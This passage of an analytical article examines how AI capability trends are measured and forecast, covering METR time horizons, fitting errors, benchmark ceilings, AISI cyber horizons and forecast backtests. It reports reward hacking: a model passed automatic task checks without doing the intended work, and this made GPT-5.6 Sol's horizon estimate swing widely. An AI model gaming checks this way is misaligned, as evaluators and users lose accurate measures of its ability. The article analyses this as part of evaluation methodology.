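| 2 | 6 May 2026 |
| 3 | 15 November 2026 |
| 4 | 29 May 2027 |
| 5 | 11 December 2027 |

METR was still publishing finite horizons after the first two dates had passed. The even spacing of the dates shows that the data do not determine t_c. A hyperbola's growth rate at time t is q / (t_c − t). If the newest models fix that rate at ρ, then t_c is about t + q/ρ, and each increase of 1 in q moves t_c later by 1/ρ. The corrected exponential grows at 1.84 per year, which implies a delay of 6.5 months, close to the 6 to 6.5 months between dates in the table. As q increases without limit, the hyperbola approaches the exponential, just as an S-curve does when its ceiling rises without limit.

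The LessWrong reanalysis also tried a curve whose horizon becomes infinite at a finite date. The estimated date hardly moved from the range assumed at the start, so the data added almost nothing to the estimate. Epoch AI's tests on later models can't settle the matter either, because they extended only six months ahead.

Another argument for a finite date uses a different measure. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* defines the horizon as the longest task on which an AI is more reliable than METR's human testers. This horizon doubled every 1.9 months, while METR's 50% horizon doubled every 6.8 months over the same period. The author expects human-level horizons in roughly 2026 or 2027. In a comment on *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)*, the same author argues that the human-relative trend is probably hyperbolic, while METR's measures are probably exponential.

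The new measure can reach infinity without any sudden jump in ability. It is the point where two logistic curves cross, one for people and one for the AI. If success falls with log time at rates β_H for people and β_AI for the AI, and the curves' heights are c_H and c_AI, they cross at

log t = (c_AI − c_H) / (β_AI − β_H)

As the AI's slope approaches the human slope, the crossing point moves towards infinity. Small errors in the human slope then shift the crossing point a great deal, and METR's data on human failures are weak. Kwa and colleagues calculated a 50% horizon of only about 1.5 hours for their human testers. They consider that artificially low, because the payment scheme encouraged people to guess quickly or give up on hard tasks. With more persistent testers, the human curve would fall less steeply and the AI would overtake it later.

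## The newest models: when the test runs out of hard tasks

The newest model in a series strongly affects the slope, and its score is often the least certain. The strongest models solve most of a test's tasks, so their scores depend on the few hard tasks that remain. METR's enlarged suite has 228 tasks, but only 31 take people eight hours or more, and none takes over 30 hours.

The time horizon estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released on 5 February 2026, depends heavily on which tasks METR includes and how it scores them. In its March 2026 sensitivity analysis, METR put the model's 50% time horizon at 11 hours 59 minutes. The estimate was 7 hours 11 minutes with only the private tasks, whose text METR has not published, and about 9 hours when METR counted every task under 15 minutes as solved.

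### Why failures on easy tasks lengthen the horizon

The 9-hour figure follows from the way METR fits its success curve, although it looks like a mistake because a model that never fails an easy task is better than the real Opus 4.6. A single curve covers all tasks, from one-second questions to day-long projects, so results on the shortest tasks affect the estimate for the longest.

The fitted curve is the one that makes the observed results most probable. Each outcome adds −ln p to the misfit, where p is the probability the curve gives that outcome. A failure adds 0.7 if the predicted success rate is 50%, and 6.9 if it is 99.9%. A few failures on trivial tasks can therefore outweigh many results on hard ones, and a flatter curve reduces the misfit because it predicts more failures on short tasks.

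A flatter curve also predicts more successes on very long tasks. Because the suite has few long tasks to constrain it, the curve falls to 50% at a greater task length. METR's figures for Opus 4.6 imply a slope parameter β of about 0.6 with the real results and about 0.9 with the failures on easy tasks removed. The steeper curve lowers the 50% horizon by a quarter but nearly doubles the 80% horizon, to over two hours. METR found a substantial drop in the 50% horizon only for Opus 4.6, the model whose horizon is closest to the length of the suite's longest tasks.

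### The regularisation error

The error that METR corrected on 3 March 2026 also made the curves too flat. Regularisation adds a penalty to a fit to keep its parameters small. METR's software had maximised

C · (log-likelihood) − β², with C = 10

The β² term penalised steep curves, although METR had no reason to prefer flat ones. METR fixed the error by raising C to 100,000, which makes the penalty negligible.

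The penalty flattened the fitted curves, which lengthened the horizons of strong models and tended to shorten those of weak ones. Suppose a strong model solves 80% of two-hour tasks, and its fitted curve has to pass through that point. Its 50% horizon is then 2 · 4^(1/β) hours, where β is the steepness of the curve. Lowering β from 0.8 to 0.7 lengthens that horizon from 11.3 to 14.5 hours. For a weak model that solves 20% of ten-minute tasks, the same change shortens the horizon from 1.8 to 1.4 minutes. Both effects of the error made the trend line steeper.

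METR had first given Opus 4.6 a horizon of 14 hours 30 minutes, so the correction lowered it by 17%, or 0.28 doublings.

### A handful of public tasks

The gap between 12 and 7 hours comes mostly from the long machine learning problems in RE-Bench. METR has published 34 of its 228 tasks, including all five from RE-Bench. Leaving out the public tasks usually changes a model's 50% horizon by 5 to 10%, but it cuts Opus 4.6's by 40%.

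Claude Opus 4.5 had success rates of 0%, 25%, 25% and 50% on four RE-Bench tasks. Opus 4.6 reached 100%, 100%, 86% and 100% on the same four. These tasks strongly affect where the fitted curve crosses 50%, because they are long and the suite has few others as long.

Public tasks could have entered a model's training data, which would inflate its scores. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of them, and METR ran simple checks and found no sign that Opus 4.6 had memorised the RE-Bench tasks. Four of the five public tasks on which Opus 4.6 improved are RE-Bench optimisation problems, and the model is unusually good at optimisation in general. METR suspects that the gap is mainly noise from basing an estimate on so few tasks.

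Neither figure is clearly right. If the RE-Bench scores are genuine, the private-only figure leaves out real ability, but skill at optimisation is a poor guide to how a model handles other eight-hour tasks.

### Other curves and uncertain task lengths

METR also tried eleven other ways to relate success to task length. Some allowed for occasional failures on trivial tasks, and others assumed no particular formula. For Opus 4.6, the 50% horizons differed by a factor of about 1.5 and the 80% horizons by a factor of 2. Most of the alternatives gave a shorter 50% horizon.

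To compare the curves, METR repeatedly left out one family of similar tasks, refitted each curve to the rest and predicted the missing results. A logistic curve with the same β for every AI model predicted them best. Nguyen and Fithian later found that this version beat METR's standard one on 11 of 12 measures of predictive accuracy. Its estimate of the 50% horizon of Opus 4.6 is about 8 hours 20 minutes.

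The task lengths are uncertain too. METR estimates that 80% of individual human times are within a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of researchers' estimates are within a factor of four. The tasks with the longest listed times probably include many that METR overestimated, just as the highest scores on an exam include many lucky ones. That makes the 50% horizons of the strongest models too long.

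METR gauged the size of this effect in two ways. It first treated every task listed as longer than eight hours as exactly eight hours, which lowered recent 50% horizons by only 10 to 15%. A few grossly overestimated tasks therefore can't account for the long horizons.

The second method, called SIMEX, adds more random error to the task lengths, measures how the horizon changes and extrapolates back to zero error. For Opus 4.6, doubling the variance of the error raised the horizon by about 57% on average. Dividing the original estimate by 1.57 gives an adjusted horizon of 7 hours 38 minutes. The simulations ranged from no change to a 150% increase, and METR can't rule out a true reduction of 0 to 60%. The adjustment made little difference to models before Opus 4.5.

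Other corrections go in the opposite direction. METR's task lengths ignore failed human attempts, and ErnestScribbler found that accounting for them raises horizons by 28 to 47%.

### From one uncertain score to a slope

The table shows how these estimates affect the doubling time. Each doubling time comes from a line through two points, starting at METR's January horizon for either GPT-4 (3.5 minutes) or Opus 4.5 (320 minutes).

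| Estimate for Opus 4.6 | 50% horizon | Doubling time since GPT-4 (days) | Doubling time since Opus 4.5 (days) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All tasks, standard curve | 12 h | 138 | 62 |
| Tasks under 15 minutes counted as solved | 9 h | 146 | 97 |
| Same β for every AI model | 8 h 20 min | 148 | 113 |
| Adjusted for error in task lengths | 7 h 38 min | 151 | 141 |
| Private tasks only | 7 h 11 min | 153 | 170 |
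| Private tasks only, adjusted for error in task lengths | 5 h 20 min | 163 | No growth |

When the trend starts at GPT-4, released almost three years before Opus 4.6, using the lowest estimate of Opus 4.6's horizon lengthens the doubling time by less than a fifth. But Opus 4.5 came out only 73 days before Opus 4.6, so a trend that starts there can show either very fast growth or none from the same scores. The last row shows no growth because the adjusted horizon of Opus 4.6 happens to equal the unadjusted horizon of Opus 4.5. A fair comparison would adjust both models' horizons in the same way.

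The starting points also predate the March correction. If the correction lowered Opus 4.5's horizon by 10%, for example, the doubling times of 62 and 170 days would fall to 55 and 126.

A fit to more models is less sensitive to the estimate for the newest one. The least-squares line through seven models from GPT-4 to Opus 4.5 has a doubling time of 138 days. Adding Opus 4.6 at 12 hours shortens it to 133 days, while adding it at 7 hours 11 minutes leaves it at 138.

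### Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.6 Sol

METR's next estimates were even less certain. METR estimated that an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had a horizon of at least 16 hours, with a 95% interval from 8.5 to 55 hours. The two ends of that interval are 2.7 doublings apart, or almost a year of growth at METR's January rate of 131 days per doubling. When METR added the model to its tracker on 8 May 2026, it included a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current tasks.

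"At least 16 hours" is a lower bound, so plotting it as an ordinary score can distort the trend. If every later model also received "at least 16 hours" and an analyst plotted them all at 16, the trend would go flat however capable the models were. Leaving them out would end the series at Opus 4.6. A censored regression is better because it includes these models but assumes only that their horizons are at least 16 hours.

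METR's estimate of the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol depended on how it scored attempts in which the model cheated. The estimate was 11.3 hours, 71 hours or over 270 hours, with more lenient scoring giving a longer horizon. The lowest figure is slightly below Opus 4.6's 12 hours, and the highest is more than 20 times as long. They differ by 4.6 doublings, or about 20 months of growth at 131 days per doubling.

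Cheating, often called reward hacking, here means passing a task's automatic check without doing the intended work. METR looks for it with language models, keyword searches and manual checks. Several people then review the flagged attempts and decide whether to change the scores.

An invented example shows why the scoring rule has such a large effect. Suppose a model solves 50% of 12-hour tasks honestly, cheats on 20% and fails 30%. Its success rate is 50% if cheating counts as failure, 62.5% if the analyst excludes the attempts that involved cheating, and 70% if cheating counts as success. With β at 0.6, the corresponding horizons are 12, 28 and 49 hours.

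Counting a cheating attempt as a failure can understate the model's ability, because the model might have solved the task honestly. Counting it as a success credits the model with work it did not do. Dropping such attempts assumes that the model would have done as well on those tasks as on the others, but it may cheat mostly when a task is too hard.

### False plateaus and false surges

A test ceiling is the point beyond which a test has too few hard tasks to separate stronger models. It can make progress look slower or faster than it is. Raw success rates level off near 100%, the maximum score, and can level off lower if the remaining tasks are too faulty for any model to pass.

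A horizon can instead rise too fast, because the curve extends beyond the tasks in the suite. Suppose for simplicity that all 31 long tasks take 12 hours and that β stays at 0.6. The horizon is then 12 · (solved / failed)^(1/0.6) hours.

| Long tasks solved | Horizon (hours) | Horizon with one more solved (hours) | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 of 31 | 13 | 17 | 24% |
| 24 of 31 | 93 | 129 | 38% |
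| 28 of 31 | 497 | 1,035 | 108% |

Solving one more task lengthens the horizon by a quarter around the middle of the range, but more than doubles it near the ceiling. A model that solved all 31 tasks would have an infinite horizon. Near the ceiling, a lucky attempt or a lenient scoring decision could therefore look like several months of progress.

One warning sign is an interval that extends much further above the estimate than below it. For Opus 4.5, the upper end was 4.4 times the estimate on METR's first suite and 2.3 times on the second, which has twice as many long tasks. Another is a score that changes much more than older models' scores under the same reanalysis, as Opus 4.6's did when METR left out the public tasks.

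Results on individual tasks also help distinguish a real plateau from a test that has run out of hard tasks. If a new model has passed nearly all the hardest tasks, an unchanged score is weak evidence that progress has stopped. In a real plateau, new models would keep failing many sound tasks that people can do, and scores would also stall on tests with enough hard tasks. The ECI showed no such stall up to June 2026.

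The most direct check is to give the old and new models a harder set of tasks. If their scores separate, the test caused the earlier plateau. A false surge would shrink on the harder tasks, because the analyst would no longer have to extend the curve so far beyond the data.

### Criticism of the small task sample

Critics complained about the small number of tasks well before Opus 4.6. In 2025, the best models' horizons were mostly between one and four hours, and METR's first suite had only 14 tasks of that length. Running a task eight times gives much less information than running eight different tasks, because a model often gets the same result every time. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third and always failed on another third, according to METR.

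The task lengths drew criticism too. *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor* describes a task that nobody completed under METR's timed conditions. METR relied mainly on hours reported by a tester the contributor had recruited, and both earned more if the tester reported more hours. METR's data list the easy version at 18 hours and the hard version at 10.

When the contributor repeated METR's analysis without any estimated lengths, the trend hardly changed. One explanation was that the AI models of the time failed most of the tasks with estimated lengths, however long they were, so errors in the estimates had little effect. The contributor warned that this might not hold for the next year's models. By 2026, the best models were solving many long tasks, and METR had estimated the lengths of 26 of the 31 longest.

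Witkin's *Against the METR graph* goes further and argues that nobody can draw meaningful conclusions from the data. He calculates that METR had only about three successful human attempts per task, mostly by people from its employees' professional networks. METR paid them by the hour, which he thinks encouraged them to work slowly, despite bonuses for speed. In a separate test on METR's own software, the engineers who maintained it worked 5 to 18 times faster than outside contractors. If experts' times would be shorter mainly on the longest tasks, the true trend would be flatter than METR's.

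Witkin also objects that METR's intervals leave out uncertainty in the human times, and expects that uncertainty to be enormous. ErnestScribbler's reanalysis suggests otherwise, since the intervals widened by 14%. But every horizon would shift by a factor of 2.3 if METR's testers as a group differed in speed from typical professionals by as much as individual testers differ from one another. Shifting every horizon by the same factor would not change the slope, so Witkin's argument about the trend depends on the error being larger for long tasks.

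In reply, METR's researchers told the contributor that they had made only as many tasks as they needed for acceptable error bars, because good tasks are expensive. They had already spent over $150,000 on timing people on tasks. They are most confident that the horizon on their tasks grows roughly exponentially, less confident in the exact doubling time, less still in the exact horizons, and least confident in how far the results apply to real software work.

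They also pointed out that stricter task selection makes the slope less certain. The contributor had repeated the analysis with only the 32 most private of the 170 tasks, which makes the error bars about √(170/32) = 2.3 times as wide. None of those 32 tasks was easy enough for models before GPT-4, so the fitting window shrank to a third of its length. The shorter window tripled the error in the slope, so the two effects together made it about 6.9 times as large.

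The reply defends the long trend well, since that trend draws on easy and hard tasks and on models from several years. It is less convincing for the newest horizons, which depend mostly on the longest tasks. METR largely accepts this and names the choice of tasks as the main source of uncertainty in its results.

### The November 2026 suite

METR knew early in 2026 that it needed harder tasks. Its *February 2026 progress report* described the enlarged suite as nearly saturated, only weeks after METR introduced it. In April, Lee (2026) warned in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance* that METR's chart might soon be obsolete.

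*AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. This result is from the harder suite that Kinniment and colleagues introduced in November. The horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

These results give no sign of a plateau, but combining them with the old scores would be risky. Suppose GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI began to release on 3 September 2026, has a horizon of 40 hours. The doubling time since Opus 4.6 is then 121 days if Opus 4.6 had a horizon of 12 hours, and 85 days if its horizon was 7 hours 11 minutes. The lower estimate made progress look slower when Opus 4.6 was the last point in the series, but makes it look faster now that Opus 4.6 is the first. An analyst can avoid part of this problem by using only scores from the new suite.

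METR also added tasks that require judgement. It asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A task can't show whether models are improving if every model fails it or every model solves it, so the evaluation-design task will help measure a trend only once some models begin to succeed at it.

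## Extrapolations compared with the models that followed

Later models are the best test of a trend line, because the analyst could not have fitted the line to them. Most of the slopes published in 2025 turned out too low, although changes in the tests make it hard to say by how much.

### METR's 2025 slopes a year later

Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released on 24 February 2025, had a 50% time horizon of about 59 minutes. At the 207-day doubling time from METR's original paper, the frontier would have reached 3.1 hours by 5 February 2026, when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6. A four-month doubling time would have given 7 hours. METR measured about 12 hours for Opus 4.6. *I underestimated AI capabilities again* gives the 95% interval for that measurement as 5.3 to 66 hours, which includes the four-month forecast but lies above the 207-day one.

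According to *METR time horizons now 10x/year* (2026), METR's original 2025 report had already mentioned the faster slope, a possible doubling every three to five months in 2024. Extrapolating at those rates would have given a time horizon of 4.8 to 13.6 hours.

The forecasts come from METR's first task suite, though, and the 12-hour result comes from the second. METR did not calculate first-suite horizons for models released after November 2025, so Opus 4.6's horizon on that suite is unknown. If the second suite lengthened Opus 4.6's horizon by 55%, as it did for GPT-5, the first would have given 7.7 hours. Growth was therefore faster than one doubling every 207 days, but the comparison can't show that it was faster than one every four months.

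A cleaner test uses only results from the first suite. The table starts from that suite's original figure of 56 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and compares both forecasts with the horizons in METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026).

| Model | Release | 207-day forecast (minutes) | Four-month forecast (minutes) | Measured, with 95% interval (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | April 2025 | 66 | 75 | 94 (48–165) |
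| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 97 | 142 | 138 (68–281) |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | November 2025 | 137 | 258 | 173 (81–411) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 140 | 265 | 289 (110–1,268) |

All four models exceeded the slower forecast, and three were closer to the faster one. But both forecasts for each model lie within its measured interval, so no single model's result rules out either slope.

The change of suite hardly affects the doubling time between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Opus 4.5, which is 115 days on the first suite, 124 days when METR ran the same tasks on its new software, and 113 days on the second suite. The choice of endpoint matters more. Ending the first-suite series with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, which came out five days before Opus 4.5, gives a doubling time of 165 days.

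### The UK's cyber series

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, publishes a time horizon for cybersecurity. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026) describes how AISI's estimate of the slope changed over six months.

The tasks require a model to find and exploit a weakness in a self-contained system, for example by reverse engineering a program or attacking a website. AISI timed human experts on over a third of the tasks and used experts' estimates for the rest. It calculates an 80% time horizon from each model's results, then fits an exponential curve to the horizons of the most capable models at each date. Claude Sonnet 4.5, for instance, had an 80% time horizon of 16 minutes.

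Each model can use at most 2.5 million tokens (the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes) per task. Without this cap, the newest models succeed so often that AISI can't calculate a horizon. The cap makes models comparable, but the results understate what they can do. It probably also flattens the slope, because recent models gain the most from a higher cap.

In November 2025, AISI estimated that the cyber horizon doubled every eight months, or grew 2.8-fold a year, at both 50% and 80% success. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* gave the same doubling time. In February 2026, AISI put the doubling time since late 2024 at 4.7 months, or 5.9-fold growth a year. AISI had few models to fit in February and even fewer in November, so each new model at the end of the series could change the slope a lot.

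AISI checked the February estimate by recalculating it with one model left out at a time, which gave doubling times between 4.1 and 5.0 months. No single model determined the slope, but the check could not show whether the next models would follow the same trend.

The next two models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, scored well above both trends. AISI's suite has only six tasks of eight hours or more, and the longest is 12 hours. Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt within the token cap. GPT-5.5 did the same on five, and solved the sixth every time once AISI removed the cap.

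An invented example shows how much such endpoints can change the slope, and why AISI considered it too early to identify a new trend. Suppose seven models, released three months apart, lie exactly on a line with a doubling time of 4.7 months. An eighth model then scores two doublings above the line, which shortens the fitted doubling time to 3.7 months. If the ninth model returns to the old line, the estimate rises to 4.1 months. If the ninth is also two doublings above the line, the estimate falls to 3.4 months, even though growth from the eighth model to the ninth was at the old rate.

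Only results from later models can show whether the jump was an unusually strong release, a level shift or the start of lasting faster growth. AISI had tested both new models within about three months of its February estimate, too soon to measure growth after the jump. It also couldn't place the models exactly, because the suite has no tasks long enough to show at what length their reliability drops.

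AISI's cyber ranges, which simulate attacks on small company networks, provide separate evidence that the jump was real. A later version of Mythos Preview completed one range in 6 of 10 attempts, and GPT-5.5 completed it in 3 of 10. The same version of Mythos Preview was also the first model to complete the other range, in 3 of 10 attempts. However, two ranges are too few to estimate a doubling time.

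Lyptus Research found a similar acceleration using its own tasks and ten security professionals. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports doubling times of 9.8 months since 2019 and 5.7 months since 2024. The 5.7-month figure lies between AISI's two estimates, although Lyptus used a 50% success threshold.

### Estimating horizons from other benchmarks

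METR often takes weeks or longer to publish a model's horizon, so forecasters sometimes estimate it from benchmark scores that are already public. In February 2026, a forecaster on an internet forum did this for Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex. The forecaster added four benchmarks to the ECI and related the capability scores of eight models to the logarithms of their METR horizons.

The forecaster's estimate for GPT-5.3-Codex was close to the 8.7 hours that their social media followers predicted on average. The estimate for Opus 4.6 was far above the followers' average of 7.9 hours, mainly because of the model's high score on one benchmark, ARC-AGI-2. The forecaster lowered the final guess for Opus 4.6 to 8.7 hours because they suspected that the companies had published favourable results.

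Google then released Gemini 3.1 Pro with scores on many benchmarks. Adding these scores lowered the estimated difficulty of ARC-AGI-2 and raised that of SWE-Bench Pro. GPT-5.3-Codex moved slightly ahead of Opus 4.6, though neither model had new results, because the two had only one benchmark in common and their ranking depended heavily on the estimated difficulty of the others. The estimate for Gemini 3.1 Pro was 11 hours.

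METR's corrected figure of 12 hours for Opus 4.6 is 38% above the forecaster's guess, a small error given METR's wide interval. The new ranking was less accurate, since in March METR still listed Opus 4.6 as having the longest 50% horizon, ahead of GPT-5.3-Codex.

### Forecasters who stayed close to the slower trend

In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel to predict the longest 80% time horizon that METR would measure by the end of the year. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives median forecasts of 3.4 hours from experts, 3.5 from superforecasters (people with a strong forecasting record) and 3 from the public.

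The panel's forecast of growth from 1.5 to 3.4 hours by 31 December implies a doubling time of about seven months, the same as METR's long-run trend. AISI had used METR's results since late 2024 to estimate a doubling time of 4.2 months for the 80% horizon, which would have led to about 6 hours by the same date. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes for Mythos Preview, so a single release provided nearly all the growth that the panel expected by the end of the year.

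The panel also expected slow growth afterwards. The median expert gave a 50% chance of an eight-hour horizon at 80% success by 2030, and the median superforecaster gave the same chance by 2028. Starting from the Mythos Preview score, the horizon would reach eight hours in about six months at AISI's rate and about ten months at the long-run rate. The expert forecast makes sense only if growth slows a great deal or if METR can't measure such long horizons.

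*I underestimated AI capabilities again* also kept fairly close to the slower trend. Its median forecast, made in January 2026, was a 50% horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year, and its 80th percentile was 40 hours. Starting from Opus 4.5's original horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, the median requires a doubling every 174 days and the 80th percentile requires one every 132 days. Two weeks later, METR published a central estimate of 131 days for models since 2023, almost the same pace as the forecast's 80th percentile.

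After the Opus 4.6 result, the author raised the forecast to over 100 hours. The Time Horizon 1.1 suite can't show whether either forecast was right, because METR considers its measurements above 16 hours unreliable.

The same author made ten forecasts about practical tasks, such as beating a video game, planning a wedding and solving the hardest problem at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The author gave five of them an 80% chance of coming true in 2026 and the other five a 20% chance. In August, Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) judged that milestones were arriving 30 to 50% faster than predicted.

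The number of milestones achieved is, by itself, weaker evidence of speed. The stated probabilities imply five successes by December, or about three by mid-August if the pace is even. AI systems had achieved two of the milestones and probably a third. A fourth, a research-level mathematics paper, was doubtful. Progress in mathematics was clearly ahead of the forecast, while progress in organising events was roughly on track.

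### The pace of *AI 2027*

*AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, describes AI taking over AI research during 2027. The group's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) compares the scenario's numerical predictions with events and expresses each result relative to the predicted pace. Overall, progress ran at about 65% of that pace.

That figure depends on how the graders combined the predictions. Averaging by category gives 58 to 66%. Across the individual predictions, the mean is 75% and the median is 84%. Because 7 of the 15 predictions concern computing power, the project prefers to average by category so that computing power doesn't dominate the result.

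Progress on the 80% time horizon was 1.04 times the pace of a central trajectory from the project's timelines model, but only 0.66 times the pace of the trajectory in the graph the project had first shared, which contained an error. In August 2025, *tdko's Shortform* (tdko, 2025) used that graph to argue against the project's faster-than-exponential model. GPT-5 had an 80% horizon of 25 minutes, while the graph showed four hours by the end of the year. The comparison showed that the graph was wrong, but it was much weaker evidence against the model behind it.

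In August 2026, the project's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) raised its estimate of the overall pace from 65% to between 70 and 90%. The graders had meanwhile dropped the mid-2025 benchmark predictions and late-2025 computing predictions, and had begun to grade AI's effect on software research separately for public and internal models. Because they didn't score the same predictions in the same way at both dates, the rise can't be read as a measured acceleration.

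### Backtests of forecasting methods

A backtest tests a forecasting method on past data, as Epoch AI did with its eight curves. In *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) used backtests to compare six methods on 38 models and six benchmarks. They sorted the models by release date into four groups of about equal size. They fitted each method to the first group to predict the second, then to the first two to predict the third, and finally to the first three to predict the fourth.

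Two of the methods use an S-curve to predict a benchmark score directly from training compute or release date. The other four use a straight line to predict a general measure of capability, then an S-curve to convert it into a benchmark score. That measure is either PC-1, the combination of benchmark scores that captures the most variation between models, or an Elo rating, calculated from users' votes between pairs of answers. The table gives each method's typical (root-mean-square) error for frontier models, in percentage points.

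| Method | From training compute | From release date |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 11.9 | 12.5 |
| Through Elo | 19.7 | 9.5 |
| Through PC-1 | 10.5 | 8.2 |

The intermediate step helps when the input is the release date. One likely reason is that the straight line uses only the few frontier models, while the S-curve can use all available ones. But the frontier results are noisy, and some test periods lasted only two months. Epoch AI's test reached only six months ahead, so neither study provides much evidence about forecasts several years ahead.

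Pimpale and colleagues then used release dates and Elo ratings to forecast three benchmarks of practical work for January 2026. Their low forecasts assume a simple set of tools and prompts, and their high forecasts follow the best publicly reported results. The outcomes come from Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*, which also reports median forecasts for the end of 2025 from 421 people, mostly early-career AI professionals.

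| Benchmark | Low forecast | High forecast | Survey median | Best score at end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (software bugs) | 54% | 87% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 55% | 66% | 62% | 82% |
| RE-Bench (machine learning research) | 0.73 | None | 1.1 | 1.13 |

On RE-Bench, the starting code scores 0 and human experts score 1. The end-of-2025 result covers only five of the benchmark's seven tasks.

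The high forecast was 6 points too high on SWE-bench Verified and 16 points too low on Cybench, compared with an error of 9.5 points in the backtest. Pimpale and colleagues had fitted their forecasts almost entirely to models from before the reasoning era, and warned that reasoning models might make the forecasts too low. They expected a RE-Bench score of 1 in about December 2026, which was a year or more too late. Their 95% interval ran from August 2025 to May 2033, so it included the actual date but was too wide to be much use for planning.

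The survey's forecasters did better on RE-Bench. They were also close on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, where they forecast 40% and the result was 40.7%. They had the advantage of seeing early results from reasoning models, at least if they answered after OpenAI announced o3. On Cybench, some had expected companies to hold back high scores to avoid scrutiny.

### Slope, starting point or metric

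The slope accounts for most of the largest METR miss. The forecast with a 207-day doubling time gave 3.1 hours for February 2026, which was 1.9 doublings below the measured 12 hours. Changing only the doubling time to four months removes 1.2 of those doublings. The remaining 0.8 could come from the change of task suite, which added 0.6 doublings to GPT-5's horizon, or from the handful of public tasks that raised the score of Opus 4.6. The starting score matters little, because METR's estimates for Claude 3.7 Sonnet range only from 56 to 60 minutes.

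The starting point mattered more for the Forecasting Research Institute's panel. Mythos Preview's score was double the published record the panellists started from. METR's evaluations usually take at least one to two weeks, so the best available model may already have been well ahead of that record when the survey opened.

About half of the error in the 2025 survey's forecast of AI companies' revenue came from an old baseline, and half from underestimating growth. The median forecaster expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have a combined annualised revenue of $16 billion by the end of 2025, 3.4 times the survey's baseline of $4.7 billion. The actual figure was $30.4 billion. But the baseline used an OpenAI figure from August 2024, and Epoch AI puts the total at the end of that year at about $6.4 billion. Multiplying this newer baseline by 3.4 gives $22 billion, which is about halfway between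 the forecast and the actual figure on a logarithmic scale.

A forecast can also be wrong because of the metric it uses. Forecasts for SWE-bench Verified were too high even though AI progress in general was fast. Epoch AI found that all the models it had tested could together solve only 87% of the problems, so to reach a forecast of 88%, a single model would have had to solve slightly more than all of them combined.

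Changing the metric can also move a forecast. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved one forecaster's median date for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028, partly because the project had switched to METR's second suite. The project defines an automated coder as an AI that a leading company would rather keep than its human software engineers.

Even a correct forecast of the time horizon would not give that date, because nobody knows how long a time horizon an automated coder needs. By August, the project's forecasters gave more weight to how much AI speeds up programming at AI companies. They also used a third method, based on company revenue. One forecaster got nearly the same date from all three methods, which made him more confident. But he had chosen the inputs for all three himself, and the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* acknowledges that the forecasters'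 existing views may have influenced such choices.

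## The slow year after GPT-4: telling a lag from a plateau

People can underestimate AI progress by mistaking a slow stretch for a plateau. The longest slow stretch in recent data followed OpenAI's release of GPT-4 on 14 March 2023. No model beat GPT-4's ECI score until Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus 352 days later, on 29 February 2024. Claude 3 Opus scored only 0.3 points higher in Epoch AI's September 2026 data, and 0.8 points higher in an earlier edition of the index. Over the next 196 days, up to the release of o1-mini, the frontier rose by 10 points.

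METR's time horizon was also nearly flat in this period, so the slow year was not specific to the ECI. On METR's first task suite, GPT-4 had a horizon of 5.4 minutes and Claude 3 Opus had one of 6.4 minutes. At the long-run doubling time of 207 days, the horizon would have reached 17 minutes by the time Claude 3 Opus was released.

### What people said about a wall

In October 2023 Bill Gates told the German newspaper Handelsblatt that he saw reasons to think GPT technology had reached a plateau. In April 2024 Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of large language models, published the essay *Evidence that LLMs are reaching a point of diminishing returns*. He argued that gains since GPT-4 had been small and that several companies' models had converged on its level.

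Both were right that no model had clearly surpassed GPT-4. But to conclude that progress had slowed, they needed an earlier trend for comparison, and there was hardly any data for one. Epoch AI's first breakpoint analysis contains five record-setting models from December 2021 to GPT-4. A straight line through their scores rises 14.6 points a year and gives a forecast of 141 for the date of Claude 3 Opus, with a 90% interval from 119 to 163. Claude 3 Opus scored 127, far below the central forecast but well inside the interval. Nobody had these scores in 2024, because Epoch had not yet created the index. Even with them, an analyst could not have shown that growth had slowed, let alone stopped.

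Epoch's trend line for non-reasoning record-setters includes later models. GPT-4 is 3.2 points above that line and Claude 3 Opus is 2.7 points below it. The line rises by 6.2 points between the two models' release dates, so a strong release at the start and a weak one at the end account for nearly the whole shortfall. Both scores lie within Epoch's 90% prediction interval. This explanation is partly circular, because Epoch fitted the line to these same models and GPT-4 has a lot of leverage on it.

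Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, made a narrower claim in November 2024, when he told Reuters that the results of scaling up pre-training had plateaued. By then the best ECI score, o1-mini's, was 10 points above GPT-4's, and the best non-reasoning model's was 8 points above it. These gains don't contradict his statement, because later stages of training can also improve a model, and ECI scores don't show how much each stage contributed.

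### Short windows mislead in both directions

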